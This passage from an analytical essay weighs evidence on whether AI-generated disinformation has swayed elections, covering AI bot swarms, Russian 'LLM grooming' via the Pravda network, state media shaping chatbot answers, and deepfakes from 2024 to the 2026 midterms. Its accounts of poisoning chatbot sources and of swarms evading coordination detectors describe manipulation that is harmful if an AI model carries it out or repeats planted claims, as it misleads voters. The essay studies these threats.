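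One of their findings counts somewhat against the demand objection. Few of the people who saw the posts did so by following a Russian account. By election day, retweets made up 75 to 80 percent of the exposure, mostly from ordinary accounts that users followed for other reasons. People can receive propaganda without looking for it, and an operation that got more ordinary users to share its posts might reach well beyond the committed few.

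### AI swarms

Marcus's revised case relies on this possibility. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a *Science* article with 22 authors including Marcus, accepts that the 2016 campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. It argues that the campaign illustrates the limits of human labour, which is expensive and slow and can test only a few variations of a message. The article defines an AI swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and work towards a shared goal. The agents vary their wording, adapt as people respond, operate with little human oversight and can spread across several platforms.

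A swarm would take over the work of running accounts. Its agents could join communities, pick up their slang and post at irregular hours, which would defeat detectors that look for accounts behaving alike. Marcus and two of his co-authors write in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* (2026) that it "costs pennies to coordinate a fake mob". In the invented budget, accounts become almost as cheap as text.

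Schroeder and colleagues also have an answer to the demand objection. A swarm can influence people without offering them a false story they already want. It can make an opinion look popular by having apparently unconnected people in many communities express it and like each other's posts. Real users then adjust their views to what their peers seem to think. Schroeder and colleagues call this synthetic consensus. It also damages a group's collective judgement, because the average of many guesses is only reliable if the guesses are independent.

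Most of this is projection, and the authors present it that way. They describe the harms as "conditional claims that may materialize", and Jonas Kunst, a co-lead author, said "We're not predicting outcomes" in the University of British Columbia press release *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026). As signs that swarms are emerging, Marcus and colleagues cite the Russian bot farm of 968 accounts, a leaked cache of documents about GoLaxy, an AI system for profiling people and running fake personas, and Doublespeed, a start-up that advertises control over thousands of social media accounts. These cases show that people are building and selling the tools, but not that any operation has yet met the full definition of a swarm or changed anybody's mind.

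Critics have said little about swarms in particular. In *AI swarms and the myth of the online public square*, the blogger pixelraider objects that the argument assumes online discussion once reflected what people really believed. The *Science* article partly anticipates this by describing a public sphere that was already in poor condition. Kevin Leyton-Brown, who co-wrote the article, told UBC that people will probably come to trust unknown voices on social media less. This is a more serious difficulty, because a thousand invented strangers would then lose much of their power. He worries that genuine grassroots campaigners would lose influence too.

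Marcus and his co-authors now propose remedies aimed at distribution. They want platforms to watch continuously for improbable coordination between accounts, and to require proof that a unique human is behind any account with a large reach. Kapoor and Narayanan had already identified distribution as the bottleneck. The two sides now disagree about whether AI can remove it.

### Chatbots as the channel

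Propaganda might also reach people through chatbots, which already have an audience. LLM grooming means filling the web with false articles so that chatbots absorb and repeat them. The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a language model whose developers exclude the network from its training data, estimates that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites are badly designed, copy one another and attract few human readers. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the sites are meant for the software that collects text for LLMs.

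If grooming worked, it would avoid both objections, because people with no interest in propaganda still ask chatbots questions. False articles could get into the answers through the training data or through a web search the chatbot runs when someone asks a question.

*Bad Actors are Grooming LLMs to Produce Falsehoods* (Freuden, Jankowicz and Marcus, 2025) tested two OpenAI models on seven prompts. GPT-4o cited the Pravda network in five answers and o3, a model designed to reason at greater length, cited it in two. Both models could correctly identify the network as a source of disinformation when asked about it. In an answer about missile strikes on the Ukrainian city of Sumy in April 2025, GPT-4o cited a Pravda article from October 2024 about different strikes. Seven prompts are too few to give a meaningful rate. The paper also found the weakness mainly in live searches, so the test is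 weak evidence about training data.

NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33 percent of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute this and criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times from Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim.

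Those citations came almost entirely from questions about very specific stories that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues call such gaps data voids and argue that chatbots cite Pravda there because they can find nothing better. They acknowledge that their sample is small and that a campaign could target data voids on purpose. Their disagreement with NewsGuard is also narrower than it sounds, because a network that publishes millions of articles a year will fill many data voids whether or not it targets them.

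Larger tests in 2026 gave very different rates, depending on the questions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covered topics with little or no mainstream coverage and found that two models each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of 128 answers. The British think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six answers supported the claims and 52 percent rebutted them.

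In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) came closer to what a voter might see by analysing 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6 percent cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. But the Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of those citations. Nearly all the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions, and their share did not rise before the vote. The answers were generally factual, although they rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated.

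This weakens the theory that Pravda has groomed the chatbots. It also fits poorly with the data-void explanation, since the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. The language of the question seems to have mattered more than any campaign to flood the web.

There is better evidence for a different way that governments can influence chatbots through training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that state-controlled media shape what models write because they are part of the training data. The researchers report that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably when people ask in Chinese than when they ask the same question in English. The effect could be larger in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media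 make up as much as 17.8 percent of the web data in Uyghur.

A government that controls much of the press in a language can therefore influence chatbots in a way that a covert network of copied websites apparently can't, and the government doesn't need LLMs to write anything. Chatbots do carry propaganda to people who weren't looking for it, as Marcus warned, but there is little sign so far that cheap machine-written text is the reason.

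### Chaos more than persuasion

In January 2026, Marcus's *The (possibly) coming AI backlash and information warfare* quoted a new essay he had written with Damon Beres for *The Atlantic*. Marcus and Beres call disinformation a tremendous weapon, "not necessarily for its ability to persuade and convince", but because it can sow chaos. They fear that citizens will stop trusting much of what they read or see, and that false pretexts will start or escalate wars. Marcus made a similar point in 2022 using the firehose of falsehood. If he is right, disinformation could do harm even when a study finds no change in opinions.

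Eady and colleagues offer some support, suggesting that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Speculation about Russian interference made people question whether Trump's presidency was legitimate, and it may have made them more likely to believe claims of voter fraud in 2020. This is their interpretation of later events, and they did not measure these effects.

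Simon and colleagues answer that people could dismiss real evidence as fake long before generative AI. Trump, for example, questioned whether the *Access Hollywood* tape was authentic. They think partisanship and people's existing trust in the person making the denial matter more than the technology. They also warn that alarm about AI can reduce trust in accurate news. Alyukov and colleagues add that the people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets, so public alarm may help them.

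The claim about chaos needs its own evidence. A campaign's failure to persuade people doesn't show that it confused them, and researchers would need to find that the campaign reduced trust. The 2016 campaign is also an awkward precedent for Marcus. If it caused lasting doubt, it did so with posts that people wrote by hand and that most Twitter users rarely saw, and the doubt spread mainly through the public argument about the campaign.

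## What happened in the 2024 elections and since

Marcus had forecast that the 2024 election would be a train wreck. Around New Year 2025, he wrote in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that AI-generated misinformation had spread as he had warned, but that its effects so far had been "less than I feared". He was still quite concerned.

Few people claimed that the worst had happened. Schneier and Sanders (2024) wrote in *The apocalypse that wasn't* that the dreaded "death of truth" had not arrived, or at least not because of AI. People have since argued about how much anyone can conclude from that.

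### The fakes that people found

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 uses of AI that WIRED magazine had recorded in elections worldwide in 2024. They classified a use as deceptive if someone intended it to make the audience believe something false, as with a clip of a candidate saying something they never said. They counted parody, openly disclosed uses and chatbot errors as non-deceptive.

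Half of the cases, 39, involved no intent to deceive. In the most common kind, with 19 cases, campaigns or their supporters were trying to improve their material. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages that a clone of his voice read to voters. Of the other 39 cases, which were deceptive, four were financial scams and 35 were political deceptions.

Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what it would have cost to make each deceptive item without AI, by hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to use a hired actor and no AI.

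At $300 each, all 39 fakes would have cost less than $12,000, a small sum for a political campaign. But Marcus was warning about millions of items, and a million at that price would cost $300 million. The estimate shows that AI made little difference to the one-off fakes people noticed. It can't show how much AI would help someone who wanted to produce misinformation in bulk, although a list of 78 cases doesn't look like bulk production.

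Cheap fakes, which are misleading media made without AI, were much more common than AI content. People make them by, for example, cropping, slowing or relabelling real footage. In India, someone cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the News Literacy Project, an American educational organisation, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI content in falsehoods about the American election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1.

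The News Literacy Project's *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard* gives the final American tally, in which only 6 percent of 941 false items involved AI. The most common tactic, used in 147 items, was "sheer assertion", which means making a claim without offering evidence.

European counts were low too. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, quote a report by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, that confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. The institute told the British Parliament that it had found no conclusive evidence that AI falsehoods meaningfully affected any result in 2024. It gave two reasons: there was little such material compared with false statements by influencers and politicians, and the people who consumed deepfakes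 often already agreed with them.

### A robocall and a rumour

Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice, asking them not to vote. The recording cost about $1 and took about 20 minutes to make. Michigan Public reported that a Democratic political consultant had commissioned it and said he wanted to raise alarms about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted him, but a jury acquitted him in 2025.

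The robocall fits Marcus's description of cheap production. Kapoor and Narayanan object that a voice impersonator could have made the same recording. They are right that this would have cost little, but an impersonator would have had to agree to the job and keep quiet about it, and software removes that obstacle. The consultant still needed a phone company to carry the calls, and the rules he broke apply to robocalls whether or not they use AI. Nobody has shown that the call kept anyone from voting. It could only have worked on people who believed the president was calling to ask them not to vote, and Biden won the primary easily.

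One of the most damaging rumours of the campaign did not depend on AI. In September 2024, local Facebook posts claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were stealing and eating pets. The first post was short, so writing it with an LLM might have saved only a minute. Republican politicians took up the story, and Donald Trump repeated it in a televised debate that about 67 million people watched. City officials said they had no credible reports of this. Bomb threats then closed schools and public buildings in the town. Trump's supporters shared AI pictures of him rescuing cats, but these were cartoons about the rumour that hardly anyone could have mistaken for evidence.

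False claims about noncitizens voting spread in much the same way. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, notes that noncitizen voting is extremely rare, yet more than half of Americans said in an October 2024 poll that they were concerned about it. The poll doesn't show how much of that concern was due to Trump and how much people already had. Still, a politician with an enormous audience could keep the claim circulating without fabricating evidence.

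### Romania's annulled election

Romania's presidential election came closest to the disaster Marcus had warned about. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had done poorly in the polls, won the first round with about 23 percent of the vote. Two weeks later the Constitutional Court annulled the result. Declassified intelligence documents had described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him, involving about 25,000 accounts that became active shortly before the vote and influencers paid to promote him.

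None of this requires an LLM. Much of the material was short videos of Georgescu himself, which the campaign got TikTok to show to a huge number of people. The available evidence suggests that this distribution mattered most. AI may have helped to write comments for the accounts, but the public case against the campaign did not depend on it. It is also unclear how many votes the campaign changed, since many Romanians were already angry with the established parties.

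The case still helps Marcus's argument in two ways. AI swarms would greatly reduce the labour needed to run a network of 25,000 accounts. The campaign also led a court to cancel millions of valid votes, which gave Georgescu's supporters a reason to distrust the authorities and his opponents a reason to distrust the result. This distrust is close to the harm the doubt premise describes, and it didn't depend on anyone believing a particular lie.

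### What the low counts prove

Simon and Altay conclude that other influences mattered more than AI in 2024, above all politicians' willingness to lie. They cite Meta's report that AI generated less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers examined on its platforms during the elections. In Slovakia, a fake recording about electoral fraud went viral two days before the 2023 vote. Marcus had listed it as a deepfake that may have changed the outcome, but Simon and Altay think distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling explain both why the recording spread and why the pro-Russian candidate won.

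Their best argument is that a mass swing would have shown up even in poor data, for example as large gaps between polls and results. They accept that subtler effects are possible, so their conclusion is more cautious than their title.

Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, an article for the Brookings Institution, think there is too little data to reach a conclusion either way. They had spent months building an archive of AI in American political communication. Political consultants sent them very little, perhaps because voters dislike the technology. Meta and Google label some political adverts that use AI, but the downloadable data omitted the labels, so research assistants had to check the adverts one by one for the label, a small grey line of text. The team ended up with 71 examples. Brennen and colleagues think that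 declaring political misinformation not an AI problem, as Kapoor and Narayanan do in the subtitle of their essay, is just as rash as predicting catastrophe was.

The two sides partly rely on the same evidence. Simon and Altay cite this search of the advert libraries as showing that campaigns did not widely use AI to deceive voters. Brennen and colleagues had the same impression from their 71 examples but did not think those examples could settle the question.

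The counts are even less informative about text, which was Marcus's main concern. A database of known fakes contains only what somebody noticed. Blurred fence bars may reveal that a photograph is fake, and a candidate can deny having made a recording, but readers in the early experiments could not tell an LLM's false paragraphs from a person's. If an LLM wrote some of the News Literacy Project's 147 bare assertions, the project could not have known, so its figure of 6 percent is a minimum.

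Investigators mostly identify machine-written text when an operator slips up or when the AI company can see the account. DC Weekly's operators published some of the model's notes. The Iranian operation that placed articles under invented bylines used ChatGPT, so OpenAI was able to catch it. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher, who said the copy seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. If the Iranian operators had run a model on their own computers, the stories might still be circulating under those bylines.

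Misinformation may also spread through channels that researchers can't usually observe. Tech Brew (2024) reported the concern that AI would produce more personalised misinformation, concentrated in targeted adverts and encrypted messages. Simon and Altay cite one study of a private channel, in which researchers analysed 2 million WhatsApp messages from India and found AI content in fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 that went viral. This is reassuring about mass circulation, but it doesn't cover messages written for one person, which don't go viral.

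Undetected text isn't evidence of harm, however. Fact-checkers record false stories that reach millions of people, whoever wrote them, so the record of 2024 probably includes all the huge falsehoods, though it could be missing a great many small ones.

Small effects are very hard to measure. Suppose AI-written falsehoods reduced a candidate's vote share by half a percentage point. Polls often miss by two or three points for other reasons, so comparing polls with results would not reveal the effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 157,000 voters who had seen the falsehoods and as many similar voters who had not. Experiments on that scale are possible. Simon and Altay cite an eight-month advertising campaign to 2 million voters that was large enough to reveal small effects on turnout. But the evidence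 on 2024 includes no such test of AI misinformation.

A half-point shift would change few elections, but George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. The record of 2024 is strong evidence against the train wreck Marcus predicted, but it doesn't rule out his milder "safe bet" that AI propaganda would influence many elections in one way or another.

### Real footage that people called fake

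If the doubt premise is right, people will also stop believing things that are true. In 2024, Trump tried to exploit the liar's dividend by dismissing real images as fake. He claimed that AI had generated a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at an airport. The crowd was real and numbered in the thousands. One viral argument was that the photograph must be fake because the side of Harris's plane did not reflect the crowd. The Atlantic Council (2024) explained that the plane was angled away. PolitiFact reports that Trump also blamed AI for an authentic video montage of his gaffes.

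These cases show that politicians will use the excuse, but not that it works. Simon and Altay find limited evidence that it can work. In survey experiments by the political scientist Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues, politicians who falsely dismissed a damaging story as misinformation gained some support when the story was in writing, but little or none when there was video. Politicians were denying written reports long before AI, so AI adds little to this part of the dividend. However, the experiments predate cheap, realistic AI video, and people may trust video less now.

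Simon and Altay also describe a small German experiment in which people who saw a deepfake found all types of media less credible, even after learning that the clip was fake. The experiment almost directly tests the doubt premise, and its result supports Marcus. But participants saw only one short clip under controlled conditions, and the researchers did not check whether the suspicion lasted.

Surveys of trust can't fill that gap. Gallup found that 32 percent of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media in 2016, six years before ChatGPT came out, and 31 percent did in 2024. The figure fell to 28 percent in 2025, but that drop could be due to AI, to politicians' attacks on the press or to the media's own failings, and a national average can't distinguish between them. To isolate AI's effect, a researcher would have to follow over time similar groups of people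 who had encountered different amounts of AI content.

Worry about AI is easier to document. Simon and Altay cite an eight-country survey in which 84 percent of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. According to UKTN (2024), the Turing Institute's year-end report raised the fear that AI threats and the hype around them were together eroding trust.

### From 2025 to the American midterms

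Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated media, told Michigan Public in December 2024 that the nightmare had been a bombshell image or recording released just before or after election day. Ireland had such a case in October 2025, when a fake news bulletin circulated on Facebook a few days before the presidential election. In it, the candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw. She won by a landslide, so any votes the video lost her would not be noticeable in the result. The same video would have been more dangerous in a close race.

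Political advertisers used AI much more in the American midterms of November 2026 than in the 2024 elections. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political adverts, had identified 220 AI-generated adverts worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project said its estimate was "almost certainly" low because AI is hard to detect. One advert showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a total of $187 million and said that 90 percent of the adverts came from groups affiliated with the Republicans.

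Before the jump, campaigns had barely tried AI-generated adverts. They spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta adverts in the 2024 presidential election, compared with $50,000 on AI-generated ones. The calm of 2024 therefore gives little evidence of what AI adverts can do.

The new figures also support the distribution objection. AI can make a video for almost nothing, but campaigns still paid heavily to show it to voters. By October 2026, they had spent an average of more than $600,000 per AI advert.

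Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the adverts did not sway voters. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. This is weak evidence, since he might have won by more without the deepfakes. The national result is also hard to interpret, because Republican groups bought most of the adverts in a year when Republicans lost up and down the ballot. Still, earlier research suggests that the effect would be small. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidates Americans chose in general elections.

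These were mostly open campaign adverts, but Marcus's warning also covered covert text. Somewhat reassuringly, Ahmed reports that chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories in tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, although most could not recognise AI-generated media, even media they had made. Foreign operations are harder to assess. Before the midterms, sources told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry had weakened. This makes officials more likely to miss foreign campaigns, so finding few operations in 2026 would be less reassuring than finding the same number in 2024.
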